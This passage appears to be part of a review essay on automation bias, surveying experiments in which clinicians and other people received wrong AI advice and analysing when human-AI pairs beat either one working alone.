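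Jussupow and colleagues conclude that only active consideration works with both correct and wrong advice. One participant who used it deliberately made her diagnosis before considering the AI's advice. When she saw that the advice differed, she examined the scan again, looked for anything that might support it, and kept her correct diagnosis. This is a plausible account of good practice, but the researchers derived the patterns from the same sessions in which they observed the results, and more capable physicians may be more likely to reason this way. Active consideration also takes more time, which Jussupow and colleagues acknowledge may make it inefficient in a busy clinic.

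### Radiologists and a change of order

The radiologists made different mistakes from the novices. None of them based a first judgement on the AI's advice, but they more often ignored advice that was correct. When the advice was wrong, they examined the data more thoroughly than the novices did, but they also more often found a diagnosis that accommodated the advice. Ten of the 12 were right without advice and eight were right with wrong advice, so the apparent harm is a difference of two people. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the novices' in any condition. The sample is too small to show how much experience protects a physician from wrong advice.

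In another check, 21 other novices saw the scan and measurements first and the AI's advice afterwards. Fewer of them than in the first group built their diagnosis on the advice, but many more ignored it when it conflicted with their own judgment. Showing the advice later may therefore have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, though with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

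### What had changed by 2026

In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues still described research on automation bias as rare in information systems (IS). In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) describe an emerging literature on when people should follow an AI that makes mistakes. But they write that the large body of IS work on aversion to AI still "implicitly assumes that increased reliance on AI improves human-AI performance". As a result, that work concentrates on positive consultations.

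The assumption that advice is correct is reasonable when an algorithm is much more accurate than its users and they cannot tell when it is wrong. Matschak and colleagues describe research on algorithm aversion as concerned with algorithms that significantly outperform people. The assumption fails when users can recognise some of the algorithm's mistakes, because accepting more advice may then mean accepting errors they would have caught.

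Matschak and colleagues counted both positive and negative consultations in their own experiment on explanations. Their model, which predicted whether a car was worth more than $15,000, was 98% accurate, and its few errors were hard to detect. To produce wrong advice, they altered some of the input data until the model made clearer mistakes. This made over-reliance easier to study, but people may catch fewer of the subtle errors that an accurate model makes on its own.

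*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* also makes wrong advice part of the design. In the planned experiment, an AI coding assistant suggests column names for a data file it cannot see, so the names may not exist. The researchers intend to measure whether programmers accept the bad suggestion, which could indicate over-reliance, and whether they then reject good advice on the next task, which could indicate an excessive loss of trust.

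Even in a study that includes wrong advice, people can score higher just by relying on AI more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. The score for appropriate reliance was the share of trials in which participants either accepted correct advice or overrode wrong advice. It rose from 61.8% with the simplest display to 66.9% with the most detailed one. The score rose because participants accepted more of the advice, most of which was correct, and not because they got better at telling correct advice from wrong.

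Across all four displays, participants overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they could tell the two apart only slightly. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, well above the average score for any display.

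## What wrong AI advice does to human decisions

Many experiments with wrong advice come from medicine, where a biopsy or a later examination can establish the right answer. An early one grew out of a British trial of a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). In the trial, 50 film readers (radiologists and other staff who examine mammograms) judged 180 cases with and without the program. On average, the program made no significant difference to how many cancers they found. But it had failed to mark the cancer in only about 16 cases, too few to show how film readers respond to its mistakes.

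### Cancers the computer did not mark

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 of the trial's readers 60 new cases along with the program's output. Half the cases had cancer, including many chosen because the program had missed them. The readers recommended further tests for only 52% of the women with cancer. To check whether the cases were simply difficult, the researchers showed the same films without any marks to 19 other readers, who caught 68%.

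| What the program did | Cancers | Caught by readers with the program | Caught by readers without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The gap was widest for cancers with no marks at all. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers with the program caught 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

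The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with the program also caught fewer of the correctly marked cancers and sent fewer healthy women for tests (10% against 14%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but this group may have been less inclined to recommend tests for anyone. If that explains the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers, it could also explain 9 of the 25 points on unmarked ones, leaving 16 to attribute to the missing marks. The unaided group probably didn't do better because of its qualifications, since only 6 of its 19 readers were radiologists, compared with 12 of the 20 in the other group.

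The readers had some reason to find an unmarked film reassuring. In earlier tests the program had put about two marks on each case, many of them false alarms, so a film with none stood out. Each set of 60 cases in the original trial had one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases. The new set had 9 unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked healthy cases, so the absence of marks was a less reliable sign of health. Some readers did not notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought the program's marks were more useful than before.

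Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), found much larger differences. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them a suggested grade for each that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

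The 60-point gap between the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes these results as a fall in accuracy, but the radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the results don't show how well they would have done alone. If the inexperienced ones would have graded 60% correctly on their own, right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones removed about 40.

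### Harm from bad advice and the loss of good advice

A randomised trial of a language model has the same difficulty. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan, studied between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional references and could also choose to read recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Half of the physicians were given the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted the model.

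Three assessors scored the quality of each physician's reasoning without knowing the physician's group. Physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% and those who received recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The accuracy of their leading diagnoses was 90.5% and 76.1% respectively, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

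If these scores cover all six cases, they understate the effect of a single error, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases would be about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. The loss would be even larger among the physicians who read the recommendations.

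But some of this loss may reflect the second group's lack of sound advice, rather than harm from the faulty advice. A physician who could not have diagnosed a case alone might get it right with the unaltered recommendation and wrong with the faulty one. Her error would lower her group's score even though she had no correct judgement to give up. The trial is therefore good evidence that physicians do worse with faulty advice than with sound advice, but weaker evidence that they do worse with faulty advice than with no AI. It also had no untrained group, so its results cannot establish whether the 20 hours of training helped.

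For *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) recruited 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether the skin around a wound showed maceration, which is damage from prolonged moisture. Participants first worked without AI, then with recommendations based on an image-recognition model, some of which were wrong. Correct recommendations raised accuracy and wrong ones lowered it, so adding the AI made no clear difference overall.

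The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with a right recommendation as with a wrong one. Kücking and colleagues describe this as a correct decision being ten times more likely, but odds and probabilities are different. If a nurse has a 50% chance of being right when the advice is wrong, ten times the odds gives her a 91% chance when the advice is right.

Skill and experience affected decisions less than whether the advice was right. Strong performance without AI multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.44, longer work experience by 1.89 and a relevant qualification by 1.40. Together, these multiply the odds by about 6.5, but the model still predicts that a clinician with all three advantages would do worse with wrong advice than a colleague with none of them would do with right advice.

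Clinicians also became less accurate when Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave them systematically biased AI recommendations in an earlier experiment. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect.

### Mistakes a real model made

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, and the wrong advice came from a model's real errors rather than errors invented for the study. The researchers trained the model on one set of breast cancer images and then used it on images from three sets, including one of colorectal cancer. About half of its results were highly accurate. The rest contained substantial errors, as can happen when a model is used on images unlike those it was trained on.

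Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells to work reliably. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI, the experts moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 38 made a correct estimate wrong and 29 made a wrong estimate correct.

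By this count, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, although the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. Even a small change in an estimate can count as a switch. If the true value is 28%, an expert who moves from 30% to 24% adds only two points to her error but may now reject a sample that was good enough to test.

The experts gave the AI's estimate less weight when it was inaccurate, but they did not disregard it. Their confidence averaged 3.64 out of 5 with the AI and 3.30 without it. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an expert's confidence in an aided estimate is poor evidence that she checked it.

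### Correcting an AI's figures

Companies also pay people to check large amounts of AI output outside medicine. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of error that language models had made on the same task.

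Each participant checked ten figures against the tables they came from. The first three were either all correct or all wrong. The researchers measured performance on the other seven, four of which were wrong. Half of the participants could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to enter the correct figure.

People who had to enter the correct figure made fewer corrections. They let more wrong figures through, as one would expect if the extra work put them off, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though it was about the same in both groups once the researchers accounted for differences between participants.

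Requiring people to supply a better figure when they reject one increased the number of errors they accepted in the study, but it may also make people less likely to reject a good figure on a vague suspicion. The study's abstract mentions only the first effect, which makes the requirement look plainly harmful. For a company that publishes the figures, a missed error is probably worse than a needless correction, though needless corrections create more work if a second person reviews every rejected figure.

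Neither group did very well, since someone who rejected all seven figures would have scored 57%. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. Whether the first three figures were right or wrong didn't matter either, although three examples may be too few to change how much people trust an AI.

The type of error mattered far more. Participants corrected 82% of figures with errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or emissions category. They corrected only 31% of figures that were in the right place but broke the rules on what to count. One of the AI's figures was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of accounting for electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

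The experiment had no group that extracted figures without suggestions. Someone who did not understand the accounting rules might have chosen the same wrong figure unaided. The 69% of rule errors that people missed therefore partly reflects how hard the task was, and automation bias may explain only some of it.

### Studies that found little or no bias

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction that other information called into question. The researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

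In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a childcare benefits scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

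These results, like those of the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues, are evidence against the idea that people defer more to machines than to human advisers. They are not evidence that people resist bad advice, since both groups may often have followed the doubtful prediction. Kücking and colleagues would count following it as over-reliance, because they did not compare the AI with a human adviser.

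Differences between participants may also explain why some studies find automation bias and others don't. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Of the other nine, five recruited workers from an online marketplace, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the result. Three others tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier research could come from participants who had no incentive to check the AI's recommendations.

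This cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were experts doing a realistic task, and wrong suggestions still had a very large effect on them. Experts also differ from online workers in knowledge and motivation, so comparing the two groups cannot show which of these protects people. The bonus in the experiment by Beck and colleagues tested motivation more directly and had no effect, but it was only £0.75, and nine in ten participants could not win it.

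### How much expertise protects people

The clearest difference between experts and non-experts comes from a study of skin diagnosis, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. It tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians with a diagnostic AI and several kinds of explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the main results. When a language model explained the AI's diagnosis, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% if the diagnosis was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

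Xu's explanation is that an expert can compare the AI's advice with what she already knows, while a beginner treats the AI's explanation as part of the evidence. A layperson who reads that a mole has an irregular border may start to see one, but a doctor who has examined thousands of moles can compare the description with her own idea of what an irregular border looks like.

These physicians' accuracy held steady with faulty advice, while the physicians in Pakistan did much worse, but the two results come from different comparisons. The physicians in Pakistan were compared with colleagues who had sound advice, and they may have lost mainly the benefit of that advice. Steady accuracy also doesn't show that a doctor can tell the AI's good advice from its bad, because a doctor who ignored the AI completely would have steady accuracy too.

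Experience also reduced reliance in the pathology experiment, but only gradually. Rosbach and colleagues divided experts into four groups by experience, from less than five years to more than 15. Reliance fell by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 with each step up in experience, so the most experienced group was about 0.18 below the least experienced.

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong grade in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong. Experience probably helps most when it gives a person an independent way to recognise a mistake. It may not help much with an ambiguous image on which experts disagree.

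### Time pressure, difficulty and attitudes

In the pathology experiment, putting experts under time pressure with a ten-second countdown raised the weight they gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts switched from a right to a wrong estimate 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. However, with only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The evidence that experts rely more on the AI under time pressure is stronger because it draws on nearly all the estimates.

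A ten-second limit also differs from the time pressure pathologists normally face, which comes from having too many cases. They can spend longer on a difficult case, and they may tire over the day.

People may switch from a right answer to a wrong one more often or less often when cases are harder. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review which found that people trust automation more than they should when its output is harder to verify. The low detection rate for rule errors in the emissions tables is consistent with this. But people also get fewer hard cases right on their own, so they have fewer correct judgements to abandon. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 90% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. When she is right, wrong advice makes her switch in 10% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones. Wrong advice would then overturn a correct judgement in 9% of all easy cases and 10%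 of all hard ones, even though she is much more easily swayed in the hard ones.

The evidence on attitudes to AI is mixed. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants a week before the task. Those with more negative views of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. Their advantage may depend on the high share of wrong figures in the task. If only one figure in a hundred had been wrong, their extra rejections would mostly have been mistakes. In the wound study, trust in AI had no significant effect after the researchers accounted for other differences between clinicians.

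In the skin study, both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its diagnosis before forming their own. For physicians, the effect was particularly strong when the diagnosis came with a language model's explanation. Experiments that record a first judgement before showing the advice may therefore understate how often people follow wrong advice at work.

### From planted errors to systems in use

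In all of these experiments where the share of wrong advice is known, it was far higher than would be acceptable in a system in regular use.

| Experiment | Share of wrong advice | Where the errors came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alberdi and colleagues | 20 of 30 cancers missed | The program's own errors, in cases chosen by the researchers |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions | The researchers |
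| Trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan | 3 of 6 cases | The researchers |
| Rosbach and colleagues | About half of the images | The model's own errors on unfamiliar images |
| Beck and colleagues | 4 of 7 figures | The researchers, who copied common errors of language models |

One practical reason experimenters use so many errors is that a low error rate would produce too few to measure how people respond. The 44 physicians in Pakistan together diagnosed at most 264 cases. If the model had been wrong in 1% of those, the trial would have contained only two or three errors. Researchers would need about 10,000 cases to collect 100 wrong recommendations from such a model.

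An experiment with planted errors can therefore measure what people do when advice is wrong, but not how often wrong advice harms decisions in practice. By the rough estimate above, physicians did 28 points worse on a case when the recommendation was faulty than when it was sound. Averaged over all cases, the loss would be 14 points if half of the recommendations were faulty, but about half a point if 2% were faulty and physicians responded in the same way.

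Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI that drew diagrams and failed in one, three or five of ten attempts. Participants then said how much they would pay to use it on new tasks, where each success earned them 50 cents. They offered an average of 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not discourage them significantly more than errors on hard ones.

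People who see fewer errors thus seem to rely on an AI more, which suggests that experiments with planted errors could underestimate how readily people accept the rare mistakes of a good system. But the effect was modest. Someone who expected the AI to keep succeeding at the same rate could have paid up to 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five without expecting to lose money, a difference of 20 cents. The actual offers differed by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the AI, so they may have expected less success than they had just seen. Anthis and colleagues measured whether people wanted to use the AI, but a person who pays for its help may still check the result.

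The kind of errors an AI makes can matter as much as the number. Suppose an older model makes 100 errors in 1,000 emissions figures, half of them swapped digits and half violations of the accounting rules. At the detection rates that Beck and colleagues found, reviewers would miss about 9 digit errors and 35 rule errors, or 44 in all. If a newer model makes no digit errors and only 40 rule errors, reviewers would miss about 28. The newer model makes 60% fewer errors, but only 36% fewer get past reviewers. Reviewers would catch 31% of its errors, compared with 56% of the older model's, even though they work just as carefully.

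This is a particular concern with the language models of 2026, because their remaining errors may be harder to notice than those an experimenter would think to plant. GPT-4o was more than a year old when the physicians in Pakistan used it, and the researchers inserted errors they considered clinically significant. A stronger model might omit a relevant drug interaction from an otherwise excellent answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, again used six written cases, which is far too few to study rare errors as they naturally occur.

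Written cases and archived images also leave out much of medical work. A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague, and any of these might expose the error. She also has more to lose from a mistake than a participant in an experiment does. But she may have dozens of patients to see and nobody reminding her that the AI can be wrong. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which film readers' accuracy in a test correlated only weakly with their accuracy in the clinic.

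None of these experiments followed decisions about patients under treatment. To count right-to-wrong switches, a hospital would need each doctor's first judgement and the correct diagnosis. The diagnosis can take months to confirm, and for many patients the hospital may never learn it. Accidents such as the grounding of the Royal Majesty show that people follow wrong output at work. But investigators rarely examine voyages on which an officer noticed the fault and corrected the course, so accident reports cannot show how common this mistake is.

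## How the bias changes the gains expected from human-AI teams

The usual argument for giving professionals an AI adviser is that the pair should make fewer mistakes than either would alone, even if the advice is sometimes wrong. Jussupow and colleagues describe this expectation for diagnostic systems in medicine. In 2019, Dellermann and colleagues argued more generally that people and AI can get better results together than either can alone, and called this hybrid intelligence. People and AI tend to err on different cases, so each could correct the other.

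The possible gain is large. If a physician is right in 76.6% of cases, an AI is right in 90%, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 2.3% of cases ($0.234 \times 0.10$). A physician who always recognised the right answer when she and the AI disagreed would then be right 97.7% of the time.

The gain shrinks if the person and the AI tend to miss the same cases. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that this can happen when people and machines rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. If the physician working alone would also miss every case that the AI gets wrong, choosing perfectly between their answers would give 90%, the same as the AI alone.

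Researchers judge human-AI pairs by two standards. Augmentation means the pair does better than the person alone. Complementarity, sometimes called synergy, means the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. Augmentation may be enough where the law or safety requires a person to decide. Where an organisation is free to let either decide alone, it needs complementarity to justify the pair on accuracy, because otherwise the better of the two would be at least as accurate without the other.

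Automation bias directly threatens complementarity. The physician can help the pair outperform the AI mainly in cases where the AI is wrong and she would have been right. Negative consultations occur in these same cases, which make up 7.7% of the total in this example.

### A formula for team accuracy

The effect of wrong advice on a pair depends on how often the advice is wrong. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $R_1$ the share of correct final decisions when the advice is right, and $R_0$ the share when it is wrong. The pair's accuracy is then

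$$T = aR_1 + (1-a)R_0$$

The novice physicians in the 2021 lung-scan experiment supply the rates: $R_1$ was 90.5%, $R_0$ was 54.5%, and their unaided accuracy was 76.6%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, instead of the 50% in the experiment, the formula gives

$$0.90 \times 0.905 + 0.10 \times 0.545 \approx 0.869$$

Jussupow and colleagues made the same extrapolation and concluded that novices would clearly do better with such a system than without one. However, the pair would not beat the 90% that the system would score alone, so this is augmentation without complementarity. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy.

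| AI's accuracy | Pair's accuracy | Better of physician or AI alone | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 72.5% | 76.6% | −4.1 |
| 60% | 76.1% | 76.6% | −0.5 |
| 70% | 79.7% | 76.6% | +3.1 |
| 80% | 83.3% | 80% | +3.3 |
| 90% | 86.9% | 90% | −3.1 |
| 99% | 90.1% | 99% | −8.9 |

The pair beats both parties only within a certain range. With $H$ for the physician's unaided accuracy, the pair beats her if

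$$a > \frac{H - R_0}{R_1 - R_0} \approx 61\%$$

and it beats the AI if

$$a < \frac{R_0}{R_0 + 1 - R_1} \approx 85\%$$

When the AI is less than 61% accurate, its wrong advice hurts the physicians' performance more than its correct advice helps. When it is more than 85% accurate, the physicians overrule its correct answers more often than they fix its wrong ones.

If the AI were right 90% of the time, the physicians would give a wrong final answer despite correct advice in 8.6% of all cases, and a right one despite wrong advice in 5.5%. The pair would therefore score 3.1 points below the AI alone. If wrong advice did no harm, $R_0$, the physicians' accuracy when the advice is wrong, would rise to the unaided 76.6%. The pair would then score 89.1%, about 2.2 points higher but still just below the AI. To beat it, the physicians would also have to make better use of correct advice.

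These figures, except the extrapolation to 86.88%, are calculated from the published rates, which are uncertain. The 90.5% rate means that 4 of 42 novices were wrong despite correct advice. If two of those four had answered correctly, the upper limit would be 92% instead of 85%.

The formula also holds the rates $R_1$ and $R_0$ fixed as the AI improves, but people may check its advice less as they see fewer errors. Many other factors could change their responses too. In *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler reviewed studies from 2018 to 2024 and identified 24 factors that affect joint performance and each other. Rates measured with one AI system are therefore a rough guide to the rates with another.

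### What experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known synthesis of the evidence. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed.

Results from different tasks can be compared using Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone, with a $g$ of 0.64, a medium to large gain. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a $g$ of −0.23, a small but statistically significant loss. The size of this loss varied with the task and with whether the human or the AI was stronger.

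| Experiments | Pair against the better of person or AI ($g$) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that someone who writes a text or designs an image can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between their answers, which is the situation where automation bias can do the most harm.

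The standard in these comparisons is strict because researchers know after an experiment whether the human or the AI did better alone. An employer has to guess beforehand, and a wrong guess may lead to worse results than the pair would have produced. The synthesis also excluded tasks that neither the human nor the AI can do alone, so it provides little evidence about them.

### Why pairs do better when the person is stronger

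Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from an earlier study that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both. On fake hotel reviews, pairs were right 69% of the time, which was better than people alone (55%) but worse than the AI alone (73%). On pictures of birds, pairs were right 90% of the time, better than either people (81%) or the AI (73%) alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone explains that a person who is better at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

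That may be true, but the reversal could occur even if people were equally discerning in both tasks. Suppose people and the AI err independently and, when they disagree, people switch to the AI's answer half of the time if it is right and a fifth of the time if it is wrong. They would then score about 68% on the reviews, below the AI alone, and about 84% on the birds, above both the AI and people working alone. This is because people who are often wrong make more errors by sticking to their own answers than people who are usually right.

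The actual score on the birds was 90%, so people may well have been more discerning with them, as Malone proposes. But the lower score on the reviews needs no special explanation, and automation bias need not be the main cause. In this example, people lose about 3 points on the reviews by abandoning their own right answers and about 16 by rejecting the AI's good corrections.

### How much of the shortfall is automation bias

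An average score cannot show whether a pair fell short because people accepted wrong advice or because they rejected right advice. Under the same assumption of independent errors, people would reach the 69% on hotel reviews if they accepted all of the AI's wrong corrections and 88% of its right ones, or if they rejected all of the wrong ones and accepted only 43% of the right ones. The 2024 synthesis combined averages like this, so it cannot show how much of the 0.23 is due to automation bias.

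Studies that recorded first judgements provide better evidence. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven sets of medical decisions in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, show how often clinicians made each kind of mistake in cases where it was possible.

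| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | Kept a wrong answer despite right advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 21 of 223 (9%) | 238 of 284 (84%) |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 12 of 83 (14%) | 102 of 173 (59%) |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 75 of 485 (15%) | 649 of 1,025 (63%) |
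| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 61 of 397 (15%) | 350 of 534 (66%) |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 5 of 50 (10%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 141 of 635 (22%) | 345 of 519 (66%) |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 540 of 1,494 (36%) | 251 of 1,078 (23%) |

In the first four tasks, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinician-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, the clinicians were slightly better than the AI, and the pairs beat both. This pattern fits the reversal Vaccaro and colleagues found.

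In the four tasks where clinician-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone, they made 385 fewer correct decisions in total. The 169 negative consultations account for at most 44% of that shortfall. Without them, the pairs would have outperformed the AI only on small-bowel inflammation. In the same four tasks, clinicians kept a wrong answer 1,339 times despite correct advice from the AI.

Automation bias also did not prevent complementarity. Clinicians judging bowel lesions abandoned more than a third of the correct answers that the AI contradicted, the highest rate in the table. Clinicians and AI together still did better than either clinicians or the AI alone, because the clinicians also accepted most of the AI's good corrections.

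Campagner and colleagues prove that if the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person changes her answer only when the AI disagrees, the pair will be more accurate than either alone only if she overrides more wrong advice than right advice. On knee scans, clinicians correctly overrode the AI 202 times and wrongly overrode it 238 times, so the pairs could not be more accurate than the AI.

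The paper describes the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it, but its own counts do not support this explanation well. In the four tasks where the AI was stronger, clinicians seldom gave up a right answer, and most of their errors after correct advice came from resisting it. The larger problem was that they intervened in the wrong cases.

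The counts may still understate automation bias at work, because the clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the advice.

### Newer evidence and a criticism

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the 2024 synthesis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023. This raised the possibility that the shortfall was disappearing as the technology changed.

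The newest synthesis gives little support for that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone ($g = -0.35$). Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

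Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone, so for more than nine in ten, readers cannot tell from the experiment whether the person added anything to what the AI would have done alone. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that some less favourable results went unpublished.

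Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 synthesis is too pessimistic because most of its experiments gave people no chance to learn. Participants in a typical study completed about 30 tasks in one session, without practice, and never found out whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants received this feedback.

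Berger and colleagues found that the difference between a human-AI pair and the better of the two working alone averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its advice, the averages were further apart, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Perhaps explanations help people recognize wrong advice only if they also learn how the advice turned out.

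No experiment in the collection varied only the feedback, so the tasks with feedback may have suited teamwork better for other reasons. The criticism is also less reassuring about workplaces, where people such as radiologists often learn late, or never, whether they were right. Experiments without feedback could therefore underestimate what people can achieve with an AI but still describe fairly well what they achieve at work.

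### Where pairs have beaten both

People and AI have little to gain from working together if they have the same information and process it the same way. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces these gains to two kinds of difference. One party may have information the other lacks. For example, a radiologist can talk to the patient, while the AI receives only the scan. The two may also have different strengths, with one better at noticing tiny variations in a large dataset and the other at working out what caused them.

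Two experiments tested whether people gain more from working with an AI when the two have different information or different strengths. In the first, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, and participants could also see a photograph of the house. In the second, participants classified images with help from AI models whose strengths differed from their own. Both kinds of difference increased the possible gain and the gain that pairs achieved, and pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone.

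Automation bias can waste either advantage. For example, a participant who accepts the AI's price estimate without looking at the photograph adds nothing to it, despite having extra information.

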